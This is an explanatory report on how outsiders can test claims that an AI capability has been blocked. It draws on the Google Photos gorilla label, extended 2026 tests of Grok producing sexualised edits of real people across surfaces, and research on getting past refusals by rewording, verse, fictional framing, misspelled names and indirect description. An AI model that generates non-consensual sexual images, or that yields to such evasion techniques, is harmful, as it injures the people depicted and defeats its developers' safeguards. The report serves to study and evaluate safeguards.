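# Testing developers' claims that an AI capability has been blocked

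## What it can mean to say that a capability is blocked

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which a developer runs a large collection of text or images through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Most people use a model through a product that a company has built around it, such as a chatbot or an image generator, and the company can change many parts of that product within hours without touching the weights. When a model does something harmful or embarrassing, the developer may publicly announce that the product cannot, or will no longer, do that thing. Users learn from such an assurance what to expect from the product, but often not whether the underlying capability has changed, meaning what the trained model can do when no filter, instruction or refusal stands in the way.

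If a company has only put a check in front of the model, anyone who bypasses the check or reaches the model by a route without it has the full capability back. A made-up example helps distinguish the possibilities. The maker of an image generator says the generator can no longer draw giraffes.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks this generator for a giraffe beside a lake. The request arrives through a surface, which is a route to the model such as an app, a website, a social network account, or a programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to send requests. One model can serve many surfaces, which may apply different checks. The product then places a system prompt before the user's words. This prompt contains standing instructions from the developer that the user normally can't see. A developer in a hurry could add a line to it telling the model to decline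 requests for giraffes.

A classifier may check the request before the model starts work. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels requests or answers and blocks some of them. The crudest filters use a list of forbidden words instead. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the company's classifiers also check stored memory, web search results and files, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

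A request that passes reaches the model, which may still decline it because of its training. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) summarises one common method for producing this trained refusal, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind they rate as helpful and harmless. If the model does answer, an output classifier may examine the result. Some classifiers check the complete answer. Others run while the model is still generating and can stop it partway, and some systems make the model try again until an attempt passes.

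The product may also send a blocked request to a different model. For example, when somebody asks Anthropic's Fable 5 for help building malware, the classifiers should send the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice about the switch. On the API, the switch happens only if the customer has set it up; otherwise, the customer's software receives a stop reason instead of an answer. A tester who overlooked the switch could easily mistake the second model's weaker answer for the best the first can do.

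OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a real image generator, describes a path of this kind. A language model checks each request before the generator receives it. A monitoring model then checks the input text and images, as well as the finished picture before the user gets it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With one of the product's two models, 77.0 per cent of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent led to a forbidden picture that reached the user.

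Those totals combine subjects with very different results. For hateful content, 87.7 per cent of the prompts ended in a harmless picture and the checks stopped 11.9 per cent. For sexual content, the checks stopped 89.1 per cent, so the low final rate of sexual images, 0.52 per cent, seems to depend almost entirely on them. However, OpenAI's figures do not separate requests stopped at the start from pictures stopped at the end, so they do not show what the generator would have drawn without the checks. The rates also do not carry over to ordinary use, because the test used a fixed set of deliberately difficult prompts.

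### Five meanings of "blocked"

In its strongest sense, the giraffe assurance would mean that the model has never been able to draw a giraffe. "No longer" would then refer to the product, which now runs a new model trained without pictures of giraffes. An outsider should see failure on every surface, from every account and in every wording. The failures should look like ignorance, with the model drawing a deer or a vague spotted quadruped and giving no refusal message. More elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do, should help very little. Even then, a model that has learned long necks, brown patches and hooves from other pictures might assemble a passable giraffe from a careful description. Developers' filters also don't catch everything in the training data, and OpenAI states only that its classifiers help to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive material.

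Alternatively, the company has taken a model that could draw giraffes and removed the capability from its weights, which researchers call unlearning. The outward signs would be nearly the same. Somebody who had kept pictures from the earlier version could also show that giraffes disappeared between versions while zebras stayed the same or perhaps got slightly worse. But thorough suppression can look just like removal. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju write that the usual safety mechanisms "suppress this knowledge but do not remove it", so a developer who claims removal is claiming more than those mechanisms achieve. Briefly retraining the model on a few giraffe pictures would help distinguish suppression from removal, because a capability that returns almost at once was probably never removed. This requires access to the weights or at least a retraining service, which most outsiders lack.

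A trained refusal gives a weaker guarantee, because the model can still draw giraffes and has only learned to decline requests for them. The refusals would probably vary in wording, and an outsider should expect them to be inconsistent, so a fifth attempt may succeed after four have failed. Rewording the request may be enough to get past them. A paraphrase makes the same request in other words, while an indirect description asks for a thing by its features or purpose without naming it ("the tallest land animal, eating from a treetop"). Either can serve as a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop. Because the refusal is trained into the model's weights, it should appear on every surface that uses the same model, at least until somebody alters those weights. In *Beyond Training*, a classification of ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026)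 concludes that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, removes controls inside the model, while controls on the platform around it can persist.

A filter may instead stop the request or the answer while leaving the model itself unchanged. Typical signs are the same fixed message every time, an error code, a reply that breaks off halfway, or another model's name on the answer. An instant refusal suggests a check on the request, while a refusal that arrives after the usual drawing time suggests a check on the picture. A filter on the word "giraffe" would miss a request for "the tallest land animal". It would also stop a request for a birthday cake with "giraffe" written in icing, which is a false positive, meaning a harmless request that the block stops. A filter on the finished picture would allow the cake and catch the animal whatever the user had typed, provided that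 the classifier recognised it. A line in the system prompt belongs at about this level too, because it also leaves the weights unchanged, although the resulting refusals would look more like trained ones.

In the weakest sense, the company has blocked the capability only for some users or some ways of reaching the model. For example, only paying accounts may be able to get drawings of giraffes, or the app may refuse to draw them while the API still does. The same prompt then gives different results from two accounts or by two routes, so a tester with one account in one country will never find the restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes an openly declared arrangement of this sort, in which a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets the same underlying model as the public, under another name and with some safeguards lifted. When xAI, Elon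 Musk's AI company, imposed a restriction of this kind on image editing by its chatbot Grok in January 2026, people disputed how far it reached. As Ansari points out, companies other than the developer may also serve the model. A giraffe filter on the developer's website does not affect their products.

Trained refusals, filters and restrictions on particular users or surfaces all leave the capability in the model. The term "interface-level block" covers any restriction that does this by acting on requests or answers. A product can have several such blocks at once, which makes the signs harder to interpret. One recognisable giraffe shows that the capability is there, but a run of failures on a tester's account is compatible with all five meanings.

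### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

A block of this type was in place years before chatbots became common. Google Photos, released in May 2015, sorts users' pictures by subject and lets users search them. That summer Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, reported on Twitter that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Google apologised and that an executive said the app would no longer apply the label "gorilla" to groups of photos. The executive added that Google was working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

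In 2018, the magazine WIRED tested Google's fix with 40,000 images of varied subjects, and Google Photos found nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, according to Firstpost's *Google has ‘fixed’ its algorithm that categorised people as 'Gorillas'* (2018). Đuđić Kalinin reports in *There, I fixed it* that searches for baboon, gibbon, marmoset and orangutan did return pictures. A Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the company had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" later.

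Two details of the test bear on where the block was. Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier* reports that searches found some kinds of monkey if the word "monkey" was left off the end of the name. A list of suppressed words would explain this much better than an inability to recognise monkeys. WIRED also found that Google Assistant correctly named a gorilla, as did Cloud Vision, Google's image-labelling service for businesses. This shows that Google had software able to recognise gorillas, but the products may have run on different models, so it leaves some doubt about whether the model inside Photos was equally able.

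The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023 with a much smaller collection, 44 images of people, animals and objects. According to PetaPixel, the reporters first searched for cats and kangaroos, which the app found. This check matters in such a small test because it shows that the search function was working. Searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys all failed, although some of the photos did show primates. The app had found baboons and orangutans in 2018, so the block had apparently widened since then. The two collections were different, but Google's explanation is consistent with a wider block. A spokesman told the newspaper that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

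Apple's photo app behaved in much the same way, except that a search for "gorilla" did bring up pictures in which the word was visible, such as a photo of Gorilla Tape. The app evidently accepted the search term and could match it to text, and only the visual label was missing. Apple declined to comment.

Google's original announcement was accurate. The company said it would remove the gorilla label and did, and eight years later users still could not search for their photos of actual gorillas. It is less clear whether the longer-term fixes worked. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a test by Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, who ran two versions of a picture of cartoon characters through Google's image-labelling service. The service attached the label "Mammals" only to the version with darker skin.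 A few cartoons in a sister product prove little about Google Photos, but they suggest that the original fault remained in at least part of Google's software after the label was removed.

A newer example from the same app appeared in August 2026. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays one user's complaint that searches for "cannabis", "marijuana" and similar words in a private photo library returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. This is a single report, and Google had not yet replied to the site's questions. If it is accurate, the "hemp" search shows that the app could still find the photos.

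### Testing from outside

WIRED and The New York Times had black-box access, meaning they could submit inputs and see the outputs but could not see the weights, the filters or the company's logs. Most outsiders are in the same position, because a commercial model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's machines and customers receive only its answers. Developers have commercial reasons to keep the weights secret, user logs are private, and a published filter would be easier to evade. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju note that the commercial providers' exact defences remain proprietary.

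Black-box testers can still infer a good deal. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe a 2024 study in which Deng and colleagues measured how long commercial chatbots took to respond, and inferred from the delays that services such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat filtered for keywords and monitored answers during generation. But the system being tested can change without the tester's knowledge. Anthropic records that it updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. For a while, then, the same question to Fable 5 could go through a different filter depending on the platform.

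The cause of a system's behaviour is harder to establish than the behaviour itself. Kayser-Bril lists several possible origins for the labels he found, including unbalanced training data and prejudice in the people who tagged it, and concludes that outsiders cannot identify the right one without an independent audit. Similarly, WIRED found that searches for "gorilla" returned nothing, probably because the word was blocked, but it needed Google's spokesperson to confirm the reason.

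## The scope of a promise: Grok's image editing in 2026

Google's promise to drop the gorilla label was easy to check with a search. Most assurances are less specific, so a black-box tester who gets a product to generate a forbidden picture still has to show that the developer had promised to prevent it.

A tester has to establish six things before the test begins. If the maker of an image generator says it no longer draws giraffes, the first is which behaviour the maker ruled out: only drawing a new giraffe from a text request, or also adding one to an existing photo. The second is the subject. A promise about giraffes might not extend to cartoon giraffes, just as a promise about pictures of people might cover only real people, or only children. The third is which surfaces the promise covers, such as an app or a website, and the fourth is which users and countries. The fifth is how much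 effort the tester can fairly make, since a single plain request and repeated rewording test different things. The last is a tolerable failure rate, because one giraffe in ten thousand requests would break a promise of "never" but not one of "hardly ever".

If the product still does what the developer said it had blocked, under all the terms of the promise, the assurance was false. If the tester had to go outside those terms, for instance by using an app the developer never mentioned, the assurance may be true but narrower than readers took it to be. A developer can also promise a block across a whole product and deliver it in only one part. Outside tests of Grok in 2026 found examples of each.

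### The statement of 14 January

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describe three ways to use Grok. People can tag @Grok, an account that xAI runs on the social network X, and it replies in the public thread. They can also open a private chat inside X, or use the standalone Grok app or website. In July 2025 xAI made the same image model, Grok Imagine, available through all three.

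Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Within days, huge numbers of users were asking @Grok to undress women and children in real photos. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone app still made pictures for free.

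On the evening of 14 January, X posted a broader assurance from its safety account. It said it had put technical measures in place to stop the Grok account from allowing "the editing of images of real people in revealing ...", even for subscribers. X also said it would now "geoblock" (switch off by location) the generation of pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear, both through the Grok account and in "Grok in X", wherever such pictures are illegal.

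| What a tester has to fix | What X promised | What X left open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No editing of images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Which other clothes count as revealing; poses; video |
| People depicted | Real people, which takes in women, men and children | How the system tells a real person from an invented one |
| Surface | The Grok account; for the geoblock, also "Grok in X" | The standalone app and website; the private chat on X wherever the geoblock does not apply |
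| Users and countries | All users of the account; the geoblock depends on local law | Which countries have the geoblock |
| Effort | No mention | Whether a reworded request is a fair test |
| Failure rate | "Prevent" | Whether a single failure breaks the promise |

The words "the Grok account" limit the promise most. Creative Collaboration's *X reportedly still allows Grok-created, sexualized images despite new ban* (2026) quoted a later version on 16 January, with the wording "the Grok account on X globally". This wording shows that the main restriction applies worldwide and makes it clearer that it covers only the Grok account on X. X confirmed that limit to a trade magazine. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* reports that the changes applied to @Grok within X and not to the standalone app.

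Many readers would have thought the promise covered more than it did. For example, the full headline of CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok can no longer undress images of real people* (2026), a CNN story, ends with "on X", which would also include the private chat and the Edit Image button. The button is particularly confusing because, as the Canadian commissioner explains, clicking it sent users to grok.com, the standalone website. Someone who started from a picture on X could therefore leave the scope of the promise with one click.

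The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called it confusing that X announced a general block and a country-by-country geoblock together. The geoblock differs in that it also covers the private chat and creating new pictures. Quartz, a business news site, inferred that a company that switches a function off by location has conceded that the capability exists. That seems right, and it makes the geoblock an interface-level block by X's own description.

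### Tests outside the Grok account

On the evening of the announcement, journalists at The Verge, a technology site, tried the Grok app with a free account. Peters's *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* reports that they could still make revealing pictures of a person in a bikini. The next morning, the Associated Press (AP) found the editing tool open to free users through the "Edit image" button on X and on the standalone website and app. AP's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) adds that a free account in California produced pictures of people in bikinis. Because the button on X led to grok.com, the AP's result there probably shows a failure of the standalone product rather than of X itself.

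On the same day, a Gizmodo reporter accessed image generation through the Grok tab inside X, again without paying, according to *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*. The standalone Grok site generated a picture of Musk in a bikini and would also remove the bikini.

The Guardian used the standalone app to turn photos of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. According to Creative Collaboration, the journalists then posted a clip on X and saw no sign of moderation. The promise about editing did not cover the app, and arguably did not cover video either. But in the same announcement, X also claimed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. If that was an assurance about what people would find on X, the Guardian's clip counts against it.

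WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* compares Grok across platforms more directly. Paul Bouchaud, lead researcher at the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, generated photorealistic nudity on Grok.com "in ways that Grok on X cannot". Bouchaud also uploaded a picture of a person who appeared to be a woman and asked Grok to put the person in a bikini, which it did. WIRED's reporters used free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States to remove clothing from two pictures of men. The app in Britain did the same after asking for a year of birth.

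Bouchaud encountered some moderation on the standalone product. Some users of a pornography forum told WIRED that their prompts still worked after a few tries, while one user in Britain complained of blocks across four accounts. xAI may have been tightening restrictions unevenly across its products at the time. If so, a handful of successful prompts shows that a gap existed but not how large it was.

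AI Forensics returned to the question on 19 January with an analysis of 2,000 user conversations. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence about the promise than it sounds, because Musk had said that Grok could show some nudity of imaginary adults, and the total does not separate invented people from real ones. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, Grok refused and wrote that nobody could reliably make such pictures any more. Only the refusal counts as a test result, because a chatbot's account of its own restrictions is just more generated text.

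Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described the largest test with a written count. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the person pictured in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, and invented stories in which that person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

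According to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the report, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January. Of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable in 31, and had said that the images were meant to degrade the person in 17. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, a fall in the rate that chance alone could explain. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not generate any.

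Only seven of the unsuccessful attempts ended with a message calling the request inappropriate. In others, Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. These results would be consistent with several overlapping blocks, but Reuters could not always establish why an attempt failed.

Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. So current chatbots can recognise such requests. The comparison does not show how many harmless edits these rivals also refuse, which would matter if xAI were to copy them.

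xAI answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company said whether anything had changed between the two batches. Musk had earlier blamed "user requests" and, as Peters quotes him, times when "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts does something unexpected". This is really an argument about how much effort a fair test allows. It fits the Reuters prompts badly, because they were ordinary sentences in which the reporters announced that the subject had not agreed.

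In early February, The Verge published a test of whether Grok would undress men, according to ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026). A male reporter uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok complied for free in the app, in the chat inside X and on the website, which did not require an account. Grok also produced images of him in bikinis and fetish gear, though it sometimes returned a blurred picture instead.

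X had promised a restriction for "real people", which includes men, but the surfaces were again different from the one X had named. The contrast with women suggests a check tuned to pictures of women, though Engadget's "maybe" is about the right level of confidence.

### Narrow, or true on one surface only?

The results from the app, the website and the private chat all show that the promise in X's main sentence was narrower than people thought. X had written "the Grok account", and the testers were using Grok outside that account. This does little to excuse X, which could have named the surfaces it was leaving out.

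Musk's own promises had no such limit. On 14 January he wrote that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", CP24 reports. WIRED quotes another post saying that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, "not real ones". Engadget reports that by early February he was saying Grok had stopped making sexualised images of people without their consent.

None of these remarks specifies where Grok is being used, so getting a prohibited image from the website counts against them. Gizmodo got Grok to undress Musk, which contradicts the rule about real people. The Reuters prompts come closest to testing the claim about consent, although the reporters ran them shortly before Engadget reported that claim. The Verge's reporter ran a weaker test because he obviously consented to the use of his own photos, although the website requires no account and could not have verified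 this. Musk's assurances were at best roughly true of the public @Grok account and untrue of Grok elsewhere.

The geoblock is harder to classify because X did not specify which countries it covered. X told Campaign that it would extend to all Grok products, and an X spokesperson told WIRED that it covered both the app and the website. WIRED's reporters then got pictures of people undressed in Britain. But the block depended on local law, and Britain was changing its law. Peters expected the new offence to take effect that week, while Campaign Asia still described it as planned. WIRED's results show that the geoblock failed on the standalone products if Britain was already on X's list, but otherwise they did not test it.

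### Tests of the account itself

A good deal had changed in the part of the service that X did name. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares two samples of pictures that @Grok generated. Around half of the first sample, some 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. In the second, from 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 per cent. Bouchaud told WIRED that bikini pictures of women had become rare on X and that the companies seemed to have "pulled the plug" on the function there.

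The second sample is from the day before the announcement and the day itself, so the improvement came before the promise. CNN's reporters had also noticed the change in recent days, and CP24 describes X's post as confirming it. The figure is a share of all the pictures Grok made, not a rate of refusal. It would fall if the filter worked, but also if fewer people asked. Since 9 January, only paying users could ask the account for pictures. The remaining share of just under 10 per cent also doesn't prove that the block failed, because some of those pictures may have shown invented people or people already in swimwear.

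Quartz reports that when The Verge tried the updated system, the response depended on the wording of the request. The system might refuse a request for a bikini but sometimes allowed requests for other skimpy clothing or altered body proportions. Quartz does not say whether The Verge used @Grok or the app. The result would make the promise false if it came from @Grok, but would be another example of how narrow the promise was if it came from the app.

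Conger and colleagues distinguish between the places where people can use Grok. On X, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Whether that breaks the promise depends on what "revealing clothing such as bikinis" includes. A one-piece swimsuit seems similar enough to a bikini that most people in the photographs would say it counts, but X could disagree without contradicting its own text.

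Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports a more direct failure. It says MediaNama, an Indian technology publication, found that Grok's X account itself still undressed women in photos that users submitted, and that results varied between paid accounts. If so, the promise was false as written, including the part about paid subscribers. But an aggregator's summary without counts is weak evidence, and the finding needed a second source.

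NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported in April 2026 that the outlet had searched X and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people from the previous month. They showed women, many of them pop stars or actors, in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. None was naked and none appeared to be a minor. Grok now declined or ignored requests to put somebody "in a bikini", but users had got results with requests that used a second picture or asked for a video. In some cases the Grok account had posted the result itself.

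Those pictures are the best evidence that the January assurance was false as worded. X's conduct suggests that it considered a sports bra revealing clothing, though it might have argued otherwise. After NBC contacted xAI, most of the posts disappeared, and some of the notices left in their place said that the post had "violated the X Rules".

NBC's method cannot give a failure rate, because its reporters looked for requests that succeeded and had no count of those that Grok refused. They also thought the number of such pictures on X had dropped significantly since January. The April review would not have contradicted a claim that X had greatly reduced the problem, but X had promised to "prevent" it.

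X's reply to NBC was more cautious than its January post. X said that it prohibits users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and has "extensive safeguards", including monitoring, prompt filters, frequent model updates and analysis of evasion attempts. It did not say that Grok cannot produce such images. At a hearing in the Netherlands in March, xAI had argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools, according to Reuters, as cited by NBC. The court still ordered that Grok stop making undressing images.

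### From June to December

The Canadian commissioner's findings of June 2026 show why nobody could say how many failures remained. When asked how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had generated, xAI said it had no reliable way to determine this for the standalone product. X Corp., which runs X, could say only that it had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. xAI therefore could not have stated a failure rate for the standalone product, where most of the January tests had succeeded.

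The commissioner accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown that the safeguards worked. He recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they did. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI refused but agreed to supply quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved. In November, two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the pictures. The attorneys general allege that xAI built the capability on purpose, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

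## Why rewording and indirect description get past a block

In January 2026 The Verge found that Grok might refuse a request for a bikini but allow one for other skimpy clothing. Such gaps are common because people can ask for the same thing in many ways, and a check on requests has to recognise each one to block it. A model trained on a large part of the internet can interpret far more of these requests than a developer could put on a list of forbidden words or into a set of training examples.

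Trained refusals share this weakness, although they are part of the model. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* explains that developers usually show a system thousands of requests it should not answer, and it learns to recognise similar ones. The model's general abilities come from much more varied text. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may therefore understand an unusual version of a request well enough to answer it, yet fail to apply the refusal it has learned. Researchers call this "mismatched generalisation".

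### Ways of asking for a giraffe

If an image generator refuses to draw giraffes, a user can reword the request in several ways. A paraphrase might use the old name "camelopard", and an indirect description might ask for the tallest land animal. The user can also change the style or language, for example by writing the request in verse or in French. Or they can split the task into requests that each look harmless, such as a horse with a very long neck, a patch of brown-and-cream hide, and a pair of small horns, and then assemble the parts in a photo editor.

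The table shows what four kinds of check would probably do with each version if each check worked alone.

| Request | List with the word "giraffe" | Classifier trained on example requests | Trained refusal | Check on the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A giraffe beside a lake" | Stops it | Stops it | Usually declines | Stops it |
| "A camelopard beside a lake" | Misses it | Probably stops it | Probably declines | Stops it |
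| "The tallest land animal, beside a lake" | Misses it | Depends on whether the examples included descriptions | Inconsistent | Stops it |
| "Une girafe au bord d'un lac", or a riddle in verse | Misses it | Less reliable the less it resembles the examples | Less reliable | Stops it |
| Neck, hide and horns in separate requests | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Sees only harmless parts |

A developer can add to a word list whenever someone finds a gap, but every addition blocks more harmless requests. A list that included "tallest land animal" would also block a request for a children's quiz poster. A classifier handles rewording better than a list does when the new wording is close to its training examples. But if nearly all of those examples contain the word "giraffe", training does little to teach it anything beyond that word. A model trained to refuse could in principle use everything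 it has learned, including that a camelopard is a giraffe, but in practice its refusals often seem to depend on familiar wording.

Rewording does not weaken the check on the finished picture, but that check has to distinguish blocked subjects from look-alikes, such as giraffes from okapis. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, measured this with cartoon and film characters. In one set-up, the check caught 90 per cent of the Spider-Man pictures, but 60 per cent of its Spider-Man alarms were false. For five characters, it caught between 80 and 100 per cent of the pictures, and between 35 and 60 per cent of its alarms were false. *InGuard* (2026), which presents a newer safeguard for image generators, includes look-alikes in its test set for this reason. For example, the safeguard should allow a round blue robot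 animal that resembles the cartoon cat Doraemon.

Newer image-reading models have not removed the difficulty. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them on whether they could tell if a picture contained a recognisable character, celebrity or logo. The best classified 67.7 per cent of 14,809 images correctly. Detecting a giraffe should be easier, since the check would have to recognise only one animal.

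Written answers are harder to check than pictures, because text can convey its meaning in code or in fragments, while a picture of a giraffe has to look like one. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested 13 evasion techniques, aimed at different kinds of check, on three chatbots. Techniques aimed at checks on the answer worked best, and those that disguised forbidden words in the request worked worst. This is consistent with written answers being harder to check, although the researchers had to infer which check each technique had beaten.

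### Removing the trigger words

Developers and researchers often test refusals with public collections of harmful requests, and many of those requests are unusually blunt. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined two widely used collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that they overuse "triggering cues", which are words and phrases with obviously bad connotations, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". By the paper's similarity measure, more than 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests were also nearly identical to another request in the set.

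To test how far refusals depended on the cues, Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicates and had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite the remaining requests. GPT-5.1 replaced loaded words with neutral ones and moved real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game world, but kept the purpose and relevant details. They then sent both versions to ten models. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, and a rewritten request counted as a success only if the answer was both unsafe and usable in the real world.

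Rewriting the requests raised the average success rate from 3.86 to 87.54 per cent on AdvBench, from 10.55 to 79.10 per cent on HarmBench, and from 3.54 to 88.06 per cent on StrongREJECT, a collection that had played no part in the design of the method. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused all 207 original AdvBench requests but gave unsafe, usable answers to 81 per cent of them after they were rewritten. Its developer could have reported a perfect score on the original test, but that score would have been almost no evidence of how the model responds to someone who words requests with a little care.

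The study does not show how much the wording alone mattered, because the rewriting also changed the setting, and fiction is itself a long-used jailbreak. Another weakness is that the same model rewrote the requests and judged the answers, although Golchin and Wetter did compare its ratings with those of people. Even so, judging errors alone could explain a rise this large only if the model was wrong about most of the answers.

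### Verse, theology and officialese

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) changed the style of requests but kept their real-world setting. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful request, and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. The models gave unsafe answers 62 per cent of the time.

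A larger experiment allows a better comparison, because every poem in it has a prose original. The researchers took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons, and had a DeepSeek model turn them into verse. Unsafe answers rose from 8.08 per cent with the prose to 43.07 per cent with the verse. A panel of three models, one of which had also written the verse, judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The panel also counted a willing reply to a harmful request as unsafe, so these figures probably include some answers that would have been little use to a criminal.

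Rewriting a request as verse changes its words as well as adding rhyme and rhythm. Sorokoletova and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the poetry study, tried to separate these effects in one open model, Qwen3-14B. When they took the rhyme out of 30 poems, five unsafe answers turned into refusals. When they added rhyme to 30 prose requests, seven refusals turned into unsafe answers. On inspection, those seven changes came from the synonyms that had replaced the usual forbidden words to make the lines rhyme, not from the rhyme itself. Moving the blunt terms from the prose into the poems did change the results consistently.

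The same researchers looked at the model's attention, which is how much weight it gives to each earlier word as it writes. These patterns let them tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but were much less useful for predicting whether an answer would be unsafe. The model evidently detects the poetic form, but this does not help it refuse. It is unknown how far the finding applies to larger commercial models.

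*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to other styles, including a theological debate, bureaucratic jargon and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the plain requests succeeded 3.84 per cent of the time and the rewritten ones about 55 per cent. The theological debate succeeded most often, at 64.68 per cent, and the memoir least often, at 36.83 per cent. Each rewrite also gave the model a task, such as resolving the debate, so the models' tendency to complete tasks may explain part of the effect.

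The three studies of style are effectively one line of evidence, because they come from overlapping teams at one Italian laboratory and all start from AILuminate requests, use DeepSeek models for the rewriting and rely on similar panels of judges. Golchin and Wetter's work provides more independent support, since it comes from different researchers and uses different test sets.

OpenAI's GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to the converted poems 6.14 per cent of the time, compared with 3.73 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 1.47 per cent for GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors. This pattern fits the general explanation well, because rewording helps a user only if the model can still work out what the safeguard has missed.

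### Famous faces and characters without names

Image generators had shown the same weakness earlier. In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and the news site 404 Media traced them to online groups that used Designer, Microsoft's image generator. Designer refused prompts that put her name beside sexual words, but according to 404 Media, users got round this by slightly misspelling celebrities' names and describing scenes without sexual terms. Microsoft then tightened the tool's restrictions.

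Later that year, *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well descriptions work in place of names for 50 copyrighted characters. Playground v2.5, an open image model without a block on names, drew about 60 per cent of the characters when the prompt named them and about 48 per cent when it gave a 60-word description without the name. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario.

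Indirect description works because image models learn from captioned pictures, and the captions of Mario pictures often contain the same few words. He et al. searched LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, for the words that most often accompanied each character's name. Five such words worked almost as well as a 60-word description. People can therefore also get a copyrighted character without intending to. But misspelt names usually failed with Playground. A misspelling has to get past the check and still be clear enough for the model to recognize.

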